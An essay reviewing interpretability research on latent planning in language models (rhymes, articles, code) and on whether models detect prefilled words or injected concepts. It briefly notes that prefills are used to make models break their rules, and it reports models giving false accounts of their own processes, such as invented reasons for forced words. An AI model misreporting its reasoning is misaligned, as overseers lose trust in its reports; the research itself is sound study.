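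Private reasoning is also text, so a model that keeps it can record its choice there. Suppose the model writes "jazz" in its reasoning at the start of a game. The software drew the word, perhaps from several that were about equally likely, and the model received it as input like any other token. But the model can then follow the word as the shopper follows his list. If the user guesses J and the model answers that the word has no J, the mistake is in the answer, so the model should correct the answer and keep the word.

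## Whether models represent words before they write them

A model that has written "jazz" in its private reasoning can keep to that word by reading it. A word that the model hasn't written anywhere could guide it only through its activations. To look for such words, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict the later word from the activations, or they alter the activations and check whether the model writes something else.

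Decoding a word with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning. Similarly, someone who sees a neighbor put on her running shoes may correctly predict that she will pass the park before she has thought about her route.

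Early studies tried to decode upcoming tokens from a model's activations. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues trained probes to predict tokens several positions ahead from the activations at a single position. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues report that Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine found little information about upcoming tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones in 2024.

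Hanna and Ameisen tested how far such results can be trusted. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe to predict which of four animals would appear, based only on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For one model, Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Next, they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other story's animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time, and the original animal usually stayed. So the probe had mostly found information that did not control the choice at that position. The test doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because later passes could still use the unaltered activations at earlier tokens.

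### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation does. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and has an internal representation of some later token or concept $t$. They set two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that make $t$ fit.

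A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might meet only the condition for forward planning. It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas," and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin." But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was called.

In the log-file case, a state that represents deletion while the model is writing `find` would meet the forward condition if it led the model to write `-delete`. It would meet the backward condition if it also led the model to add `-mtime +30` to protect the recent logs. The backward condition is therefore closer to Anscombe's idea of a formal cause, because earlier parts of the command would be there for the sake of a later one.

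### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

The shortest possible plan concerns the word after next. To continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is," a writer has to choose "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper." Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen3 family 458 descriptions of this kind. When "a" was correct, every model chose it more than 80 percent of the time, but "a" is the more common article, and the two smallest models always wrote it. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters were also reliable when the noun needed "an."

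To find out why, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activations as a long list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each tends to respond to a single concept, so researchers can label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. In Qwen3 14B, features for accountants were active before the model wrote the article, and they strengthened other features that promoted "an." Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Where the model had got the article wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, while doing the same to randomly chosen features did not help. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

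When Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features, so that the accountant features could only affect "an" directly, the effect became much weaker. This suggests that the accountant features don't simply promote "an" by association. The model might still treat "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers reply that models behave similarly when there were five dogs and four left. The model then has to write "there is 1," and "is 1" is unlikely to be stored as a word. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the long-word explanation for "a" and "an."

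The dog sentences also show that a model can work out a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. Small models often wrote "there are 1 dog." They had the right number, but it had not influenced the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen also supplied the wrong verb or article themselves, which gives some evidence about the error test. After the wrong verb, small models still wrote the correct number of dogs, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Larger models often changed the number, and after a mistaken "is" they tended to write 1 however many dogs were left. After a wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun only 30 to 40 percent of the time. In these cases the larger models mostly changed what they were going to write to fit the existing text, as the detective adjusts his list. The shopper would have corrected the mistake, but the models had no chance to do so because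 the researchers looked only at the next word.

### The carrot and the rabbit

A model can benefit from planning a whole line when the line has to rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, under greedy decoding, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

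The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features, which in turn had activated features for these two candidate words. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without planning how it would end and then picking a last word that rhymed and made sense.

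They then altered the features at the line break and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit." When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, "green" became the likely ending. The alteration had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The researchers traced the causes of the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features had strengthened features that are active before comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit," the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit." So this plan met the conditions for both backward and forward planning.

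To test the method more widely, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The second line ended with the added word in 70 percent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," which the model originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night." With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

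Neither of the new endings rhymes with "light," even though the need to rhyme was the reason to plan an ending. The model still built a sensible sentence around the added word. This shows how strongly the features control the line, but also that the model did not reject an ending that was wrong for the poem. We would expect a poet who thought of "rabbit" at that point to notice that it didn't rhyme.

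It is also unclear whether the features represent a word or its meaning. One line the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare." Hanna and Ameisen found something similar with Spanish articles. The few planning features in the Qwen3 models responded to the English word for the upcoming noun. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so such a feature can't by itself determine whether to write "el" or "la," and the models did worse on this task.

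The plan may not have been settled at the line break, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active there. Someone with two possible rhymes in mind knows that her line will end in one of them but not yet which. If Haiku's features amounted to knowledge at that point, Haiku likewise knew only a short list of possible endings.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may improvise the rest, or the tools may miss some plans. They also estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are ones where it did. The rabbit couplet is good evidence that a model can plan a line, but not that models usually do.

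### The same task in other models

A successful rhyme doesn't by itself indicate a plan. Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their test for planning resembles Hanna and Ameisen's. To pass, a feature must promote a later word, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, remove the later word and change at least one word between them. No feature passed. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

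Hanna and Ameisen studied how models complete rhyming couplets, using 985 first lines. Qwen3 14B rhymed with about 60 percent of them. When it began the second line, there was little sign that it represented the word it would end on. Near the end of the line, features that respond to approaching line endings made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match. Artificially strengthening those features made models rhyme more than two words early and sometimes keep rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray."

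The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The two largest models they steered this way wrote the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from the second line the steered model had written and had the steered model complete it. They did the same with the original second line. If the model had been building up to the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to finish the new line with that rhyme than the original line, but there was no clear difference.

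Models showed signs of planning a few words ahead. Some features for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night." When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like these during ordinary stories, models sometimes wrote whole phrases to fit the word in, such as "had a recurring dream," and larger models did so more often. But such features occurred in only a small minority of the couplets.

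In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models represent an upcoming rhyme. They tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger ones, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme far better than a probe at later positions did. This was specific to poetry, since in ordinary text a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

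Ma and Rui next swapped the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this made the model use the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In every other model, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, even though the probe could find the rhyme there. Swapping the activations at the last word of the first line did work in those models, so they evidently kept going back to that word for the rhyme.

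The Gemma result rests on five pairs of prompts with 20 samples for each, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 48 to 78 percent. Evidence about how the model does this makes the result more convincing. Up to about the thirtieth layer, the model relied on the last word of the first line, and after that on the line break. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Changing only what those heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break redirected 57 percent of samples.

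| Model | Where altering the activations changed the rhyme | Did the planned ending shape the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | At the line break | Yes, in some poems |
| Gemma 3 27B | At the line break | Not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | At the end of the first line | Little evidence, except in short phrases |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | At the last word of the first line | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | Only just before the rhyming word | No, in the one couplet tested |

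How to interpret the Qwen3 results depends on where the representation occurs. At the word "stayed", a state representing the sound "-ayed" represents something the model has just read. Because this state helps cause the later rhyme, it counts as forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it need not be about the future. A "rabbit" feature at a line break is a better candidate for a representation of a future word, since "rabbit" has not yet appeared.

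The negative results may not apply to current agents, which are larger and were trained differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the network failed to predict it. Training a network on its own output may encourage planning more, because the network must continue from the words it chose, even bad ones. Agents like the one clearing log files have usually had a lot of this training.

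### Plans in code and over longer distances

Code is closer than poetry to the log-file case, and Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. One was to sort a list of school subjects by their marks, for which the model wrote code along these lines:

`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The `1` tells the computer to sort by the second item in each pair. When the model was about to write the comma after `marks`, a feature was already promoting the `1`. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model had written the comma because it was going to write the `1` after it.

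The method found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had two plans for a formula, one leading to the correct "2" and the other to a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that assistant training improves a model's plans but does not create its ability to plan.

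However, their criteria may be too loose. When the assistant version solved the same formula task, the earliest "planning" feature was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The network seems unlikely to have worked out any part of a formula by then. Nainani and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their features promote one relevant token along with several unrelated ones. Suppressing such a feature could disrupt the program without removing a plan.

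How far ahead a network prepares seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial problems and compressed their activations into a limited set of codes. They then measured how much the code $A$ for the model's processing of the prompt had in common with the code $B$ for its state when it wrote a later token:

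$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This quantity, called mutual information, is zero when knowing one code doesn't help in guessing the other. It fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens when the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar, but stayed high when they had to find a path through a network of numbered points. On short paths, the processing of the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first, as if the models were working backward from the goal.

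Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. The models' activations shared more information with the correct route they did not take than with the decoy, about 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.5 times as much on longer ones. The models therefore seem to have distinguished routes that reach the goal from one that doesn't, including a route they never wrote. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter any activations, so they could not tell whether the models used this information to choose a route.

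The same reservation applies to Yan, Zhu and Sanborn's experiment with guesses of people's heights, in which later guesses became easier to decode as the model's own output accumulated. The model's plan may have become firmer, but the text also becomes more informative as it grows. An administrator who had read the log-file agent's output up to `-mtime +30` could make a good guess at `-delete` too.

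*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* provides stronger evidence for a long-distance plan. Altering the model's activations changed its answer, and some of the reasoning supported the new answer with false premises. Those premises lead up to the answer roughly as "like a" leads up to "rabbit," so the result goes some way toward meeting the backward condition over a much longer text.

### Alternatives the model did not choose

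People who act intentionally have often considered doing something else. If the log-file agent had weighed listing the files against deleting them, its activations might represent both options. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains why it is difficult to show that a network weighed its options. The network may contain information about a possible future without having worked through that future during the decision, and it may have worked through it without using the result to choose. At best, a probe provides evidence that the network contains the information.

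Sion tested this on Gemma 4 31B, using maze-like problems in which the model had to answer A or B. Sion used a probe on the model's activations to identify a place along the route that the model rejected. In a test whose criteria Sion had fixed in advance, the probe was correct for both mazes in a related pair only 2 percent of the time. A method that used a few features of the text and the model's answer, without using activations, was correct for both 19.5 percent of the time.

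The negative result became less clear when Sion found that the probe couldn't reliably identify places printed in the prompt. A better probe identified the right place in both mazes about 69 percent of the time. But each maze had only two places at that distance, one on each route, so identifying the one on the chosen route was enough to find the other by elimination. A program that did this scored 82 percent.

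Sion then built pairs of mazes that differed only in which of two continuations of the rejected route led to a reward. The chosen route and the list of places stayed the same. A program that used only the model's choice and the list of places would give the same answer for both mazes in a pair, so it could be right only half the time. The probe was right about the rejected route 52.1 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance, and identified the continuation of the chosen route 75.6 percent of the time.

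These later tests were exploratory and covered one model, and Sion did not try altering the activations. They don't show that Gemma ignores the route it rejects. They also don't contradict the results of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who trained their models specifically to find paths and studied cases where the unused routes were as good as the ones taken. The problem of elimination would also arise with the log-file agent. A probe that could decode `-print` as the rejected option might only be detecting `-delete`, which leaves `-print` as the alternative.

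### From a cause to knowledge

Haiku's "rabbit" features helped cause what it wrote. The best evidence is that the line ended in "green" when "green" was substituted for "rabbit." Suppressing almost any important part of a network would change the line somehow, but only a specific intervention would make it end in "green." A similar experiment on the log-file agent would replace a state representing deletion with one representing copying while the model writes `find`. The model should then complete the command so that it copies the old files.

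A feature can cause a word without representing the writing of it. Hanna and Ameisen observe that their planning features seem simply to represent the planned word, and are not specific to planning. For example, a feature for accountants is also active when the model reads about accountants. To show that the network represents "rabbit" as the word *it* is going to write, researchers would also need to show that its activations differ when someone else is about to write the next line. They could compare activations at the line break before the model's own second line with those at the line break before the user's line. If the activations were the same, they would represent how the poem is likely to continue, regardless of who continues it.

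Knowledge would also require that the state guiding the line inform what the model says about it. Researchers could interrupt Haiku after "His hunger was" and ask which word it plans to end the line with. They could then add the representation of "green" at the line break, leave the visible text unchanged, and ask again. If the answer changed from "rabbit" to "green," the model would be reporting its plan and not just guessing from the text. Researchers could also insert an unexpected word mid-line. If the model found a new way to end on "rabbit," it would be correcting its output to match the plan, as the error test requires.

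Lindsey and colleagues did compare an internal process with the model's own account of it, though for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the size of the sum along one path, computed its last digit, 5, along another, and combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They point out that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add in a different way.

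Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but that doesn't settle whether it knew what it was doing. On Anscombe's view, people know that they are adding the two numbers, even though they can't say how their brains retrieve the sum of 6 and 9. Asking Haiku about a planned word would be a fairer test, since people can usually say what they are about to write.

Haiku's "rabbit" features at the line break depend only on the text up to that point. If someone replaced the model's second line with one that ended in a different word, the network would still compute "rabbit" at the line break when it read the poem back. The mismatch between the planned word and the forged line would be a sign that something was wrong, which the words alone might not reveal.

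## Whether a model can tell its own words from words put in its mouth

If someone replaces a model's words, the network's earlier computations may remain, and their mismatch with the new words could reveal the change. Suppose someone edits the log-file agent's turn so that its command deletes every file in the folder, regardless of age. The user asks, "Did you mean to do that?" and the model says no.

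The model could have reached this answer by judging the text afresh, as any administrator reading the transcript could. The user wanted only old logs removed, and a careful agent would have set an age limit, so the command probably isn't the agent's own. A model may also judge who wrote a turn by the turn's style, or by whether the turn completed the task.

Alternatively, the model could have used activations that preceded the command and represented what it was about to write. Only this would resemble an agent's knowledge of her action. A shopper who finds margarine in his basket knows it is a mistake because he meant to buy butter. He doesn't have to consider what a person like him would usually buy.

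The answer "no" doesn't show whether the model made a fresh judgment or used a stored prediction. The two normally agree because the text determines the activations. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the activations while keeping the words the same.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread," in place of the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it or if it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

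Lindsey then used concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a concept to a running model. To obtain the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey added this pattern at the positions of the sentence preceding the forced word, without changing the text.

The test used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word. Another Claude model judged whether each reply called the word accidental or unintended, and Lindsey calls the share that did the "apology rate." When Lindsey injected the matching concept in layers slightly past the middle of Claude Opus 4.1, the rate fell significantly. The model then claimed the forced word as its own and made up a reason why the sentence had suggested it. In the bread example, though, it found its explanation bizarre and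 backed away from it. Lindsey didn't count such replies as apologies, so the measured drop may include some replies in which the model ended up doubting the word.

Lindsey also injected patterns for unrelated words, to check that the effect didn't come from any disturbance at all. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies relative to both this control and runs without an injection. Injecting the matching pattern after the forced word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant that word, did not have a similar effect.

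This is a problem for the strongest form of the reading view. The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so a reader who had only the words would have given the same answer both times. The model's answer depended on activations from before the forced word. A defender of the view can reply that in ordinary use the text determines those activations, so the model still learns everything from its text, though it learns more from that text than another reader would.

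The result also links an earlier state to a later report, which the "rabbit" experiment did not do. This helps the view that a forward pass can hold practical knowledge, but the model's report was false. It had not written "bread," and it claimed the word only because someone had planted a sign that it had meant to write it. The model therefore didn't know what it had done, although the same mechanism might give it knowledge when nobody interferes, just as people who are fooled by optical illusions can still see what is in front of them at other times.

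It is less certain that the planted state counts as an intention. The model has to decide whether the sentence would have brought "bread" to mind. Later passes draw on the sentence's positions, where bread is now represented, so even a model that worked out its answer from scratch might conclude that the word fits. Lindsey allows for a range of mechanisms between recomputing from the raw words and consulting a stored prediction. Researchers could come closer to altering only what the model was about to say by injecting the pattern at the last position before the forced word, where the network computes its prediction for that word.

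Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the model's turn with what the network had predicted there. This would be useful to an assistant, because people often use prefills to get a model to break its rules. But Lindsey also warns that introspection still usually fails. The experiment used very few prompts, and concept injection never occurs in the models' training or ordinary use.

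### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of recognition without asking the model anything. One sign was that the five trained assistants had lower entropy on their own answers. They also gave all the answers to the base version of one assistant, Llama 3.1 70B. The base model had nearly the same entropy on the answers its trained version had written as on the others, so the effect comes from assistant training.

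Models have lower entropy on their own text even when they aren't writing as the usual assistant character. When told to write as pirates or as scientists, each of the five models still had the lowest entropy on its own text. In a separate test with Llama alone, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the default assistant.

To explain the effect, they measured how surprising each token was to the network. If the network gave a token the probability $p$, its surprise is $S = -\ln p$, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of 1 percent. When the software draws a token from the network's own probabilities, its surprise is on average equal to their entropy, $H$. A token that someone else inserts will often be more surprising. The researchers added tokens of different probabilities to fixed texts and found that the entropy of the next prediction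 changed roughly according to

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

where $a$ is how sensitive the model is to excess surprise and $\beta$ is the change that occurs even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. Suppose the entropy is 0.7 and someone inserts a token with a probability of 1 percent. The fraction on the right is then (4.6 − 0.7)/0.7, or about 5.6, which pushes the entropy up. For the model's own tokens the fraction averages zero, which leaves only $\beta$. In the trained model, $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of an assistant's reply, so the model became more certain there even after a token of ordinary surprise.

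Asvin G. and Lindsey also raised and lowered the entropy by pushing the activations along the directions that represent surprise. Pushing them along directions that represent entropy itself made almost no difference. So the representation of surprise helps control how certain the network is about the next token, and this could explain at least part of the effect of reading its own text.

They interpret these results as part of the shift from simulation toward "enaction." A model that enacts a character would treat its own internal states as determining what the character does next, and its outputs as actions that affect its later inputs. They expected such a model to recognize when it is acting, be more certain at those times, and form firmer plans.

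The entropy results fit this hypothesis but don't require it. A network predicts every token it reads, so it can assign low probability to a user's words as well as to changes in its own. The base model's predictions also became more certain after high-probability tokens. In another model, OLMo 3, the effect appeared after training on fixed example answers, before any training on the model's own output, so a model can acquire it without acting. Defenders of the reading view can therefore say the model is reading a kind of text it predicts easily. The effect also differs from the knowledge an agent can express, since a drop in entropy isn't a claim to have written anything.

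### Checking an answer against a stored topic

The other part of the enaction hypothesis concerns plans. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and sampled 50 replies to each. The trained model wrote about far fewer topics than the base model. This shows that the request largely determines the topic, but a strong preference for one food doesn't show that the model picked it before writing.

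The researchers then made the reply begin with words such as "Haggis is." The rest of the reply had higher entropy when this opening followed the open-ended request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. In the base model, the entropy was lower after the open-ended request. The opening may have conflicted with a topic the trained model had already chosen, or it may have raised the entropy just by being an unlikely way to begin.

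To test whether the model could report such a change, the researchers told it there was a 50 percent chance that someone else had written the start of its reply. It had to answer the question, examine its answer and judge whether this had happened. The researchers then replaced the key-value cache entries at the user's words with entries from the matching specific request, leaving the visible text unchanged.

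| What the transcript contained | Entries swapped in at the user's words | Verdict without the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" and a freely chosen answer | From "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| "Think of a food" and an answer that someone began with "Haggis is" | From "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The swap produced false alarms on all eight subjects for at least one choice of when to apply it. The reverse test used five subjects on which the model reliably noticed a prefill, giving that verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The swap reduced that probability to less than 0.01 on four subjects and to 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements.

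The swap worked even when the researchers waited until the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. By then the network had already processed every word of the answer with the original cache. So the model compared the answer with the cache entries at the user's words only when it had to give a verdict, rather than settling the verdict while writing and storing it.

This is one reason to think the verdict and the drop in entropy come from separate mechanisms. The drop in entropy happens while the model reads, whether or not anyone asks about it, and surprise helps produce it. The model makes the comparison behind the verdict when asked.

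A more direct test supports the same conclusion. At each layer, the researchers calculated how the swap changed attention's output, then separated the part of that change along the directions that represent entropy and surprise from the rest. Adding only the first part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap. So the model doesn't reach its verdict by noticing its own surprise, at least as the researchers measured it.

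They describe the entries at the user's words as the model's stored intent. But the swapped entries came from a request that mentions haggis, so they contain information about that request, not only an intention to write about haggis. After the swap, the network has this information alongside an answer about some other food. A bystander who saw that request above that answer would also suspect that something was wrong. The model might therefore be checking whether the answer fits the request, not whether it fits what it meant to write.

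Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food," yet the unaltered model still called that opening a prefill, so fit with the request can't be the whole explanation. But the model might have worked out afresh that it would have chosen something else. A better test would keep the open-ended request and change only the food the model had settled on. Lindsey's experiment comes closer to this, since its sentences had nothing to do with the injected words.

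Llama may give plausible reasons for its verdicts that aren't what led to them, like people defending a photograph they didn't choose. In one published transcript, without any swap, it justified a verdict of "prefilled" by calling the first sentence more poetic than its usual tone, but the instructions had told it to look for changes in style. In the swapped runs the words stayed the same, so style can't explain why the verdict changed.

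On the extended view, the stored entries are part of the agent, and the swap tampers with its memory of the conversation. This view describes the experiment well whether the entries hold an intention or only the request, while the forward-pass view requires them to hold an intention. Even then, the model would be checking a finished answer. The researchers didn't test whether it uses the stored topic to correct an answer while writing it.

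### Noticing an injected concept

If a model can consult its earlier states, it might also notice when someone changes them. In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their network and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

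Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed another possible clue by stopping the injection before they asked about it. They altered only the cache for an earlier exchange whose words they had fixed in advance. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder 32B whether it detected an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent.

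They also read out what the network would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. So a model may carry information about a change to its earlier states and still answer that nothing happened.

The model was less able to tell what had happened to it. It did about as well when the researchers told it, falsely, that they had retrained it to favor a concept as when they described the injection correctly. The added document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, cutting its accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. If a person could say whether someone had interfered with her only after reading the right essay, we would hesitate to say that she had known all along.

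A "yes" may also have little to do with introspection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) points out that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an injection caused almost no change in the probability of "yes" on factual questions with clear answers, but raised it by up to 26 percentage points on questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

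Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about 75 percent of the time. If the model had some access to the content, its wrong guesses would probably be related to the right answer.

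Lederman and Mahowald also put one of the concept words in the model's own turn, so that it seemed to respond to the instructions by saying "Bread." Without an injection, the models never mistook the word for an injected thought. When the researchers injected the same concept, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. This result counts against the idea that models detect injections by reading odd words in their own turn. It suggests that they notice an internal disturbance and then use whatever clues they have to guess its content.

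Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model toward a concept, with no direct change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore be reporting that something is odd, whatever the cause. Singh and colleagues add that accurate detection wouldn't be enough to show self-monitoring, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could also be accurate.

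Researchers can easily mistake a model's reading of its input for introspection. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. When they trained the labeling procedure on shuffled data, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common label.

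*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a mechanism that is more complicated than Singh and colleagues' rule but also works somewhat like an alarm. In Gemma 3 27B, one set of features responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses another set that would otherwise make the model answer "no." Different features, mostly in later layers, identify the injected concept. The base model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one.

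In the same work, OLMo 3.1 still could not tell injections from ordinary trials after training on example answers. It could after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's tests of the closely related OLMo 3, training on examples was enough to lower the model's entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn. Recognizing one's own text and noticing an injection therefore seem to develop separately.

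These criticisms are weaker against the forced-word test. The model usually disowned the forced word, but the injection made it accept the word. An alarm that responded to any disturbance should make the model more suspicious, and it couldn't explain why the matching concept reduced apologies more than an unrelated one. The result of the forced-word test depends on content, which matters because an agent who knew only that something was wrong would not know what she had meant to do.

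### Swapping words in a running answer

Cetoli interfered with the text instead of the activations. While 19 models answered 100 factual questions, a program replaced each "the" as they wrote it. The replacements were 100 everyday words, such as "canoe," and the phrase "Mandela effect," which refers to a shared false memory. Three of the 19 models then judged the replies.

Depending on the model, 62 to 97 percent of replies became repetitive, incoherent or fixated on the odd word. In fewer than 0.1 percent of all replies, the model stated that someone or something had replaced a word, and no model did so in more than 1.3 percent of its replies. Yet in every model, the tokens that followed a swap were more surprising than those in an untouched answer. The models with the largest rise in surprise weren't the ones that commented most.

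| Model | Rise in surprise after a swap | Replies that called a word odd | Replies that stated a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% |

Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally. But the rise in surprise doesn't show that a model registers a change to its *own* words. A sentence with "canoe" in place of "the" is hard to continue no matter who wrote it, and the network might react the same way to a user's typing error. A test of whether authorship matters would need to compare swaps in the model's turn with the same swaps in the user's turn.

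Some replies corrected the mistake. One model began its answer about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra," then wrote, "Wait, I mean Canberra." This is the shopper's kind of correction, like that of the speakers who heard the wrong color through a headset and said "I mean gray." But the model could work out "Canberra" from the question, so it didn't need to remember what it had meant to write.

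When models did explain the odd word, they usually got the cause wrong. One model correctly answered how many days there are in a week, and the program then replaced its next word, "the," with "Rowboat." The model apologized and claimed that it had meant to say "That's all!" Another model blamed the word "doormat" on a typing error in the user's question. If these models had any record of what they had been about to write, they didn't use it in their explanations.

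The low figure for stated replacements may understate what the models could report, because Cetoli did not ask them whether anything had changed. Cetoli chose not to ask because yes-or-no questions can invite a "yes." According to Cetoli, two other groups altered models' written reasoning, asked the models about it, and found modest rates of detection. The program also kept replacing "the" while Cetoli's models tried to explain, so one reply about leap years contains the sentence "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word." These models were also fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and several were compressed.

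The derailed replies fit the idea that the context window serves as a model's working memory. The model keeps building on the altered words, much as Otto would walk to the wrong street if someone changed the address in his notebook. The replies also fit the reading view, which predicts that a model will go wrong if its only record of what it wrote is inaccurate. Neither view predicts how often a model will object to the altered words.

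### Being told that one chose the other answer

Wu left the transcript intact and had the user misdescribe it. Fifteen models compared pairs of responses, chose the better one in each pair and gave their reasons. The user then congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. The participants in Wu's human study could no longer see their original choice when they explained it, but the models still had theirs in the context window.

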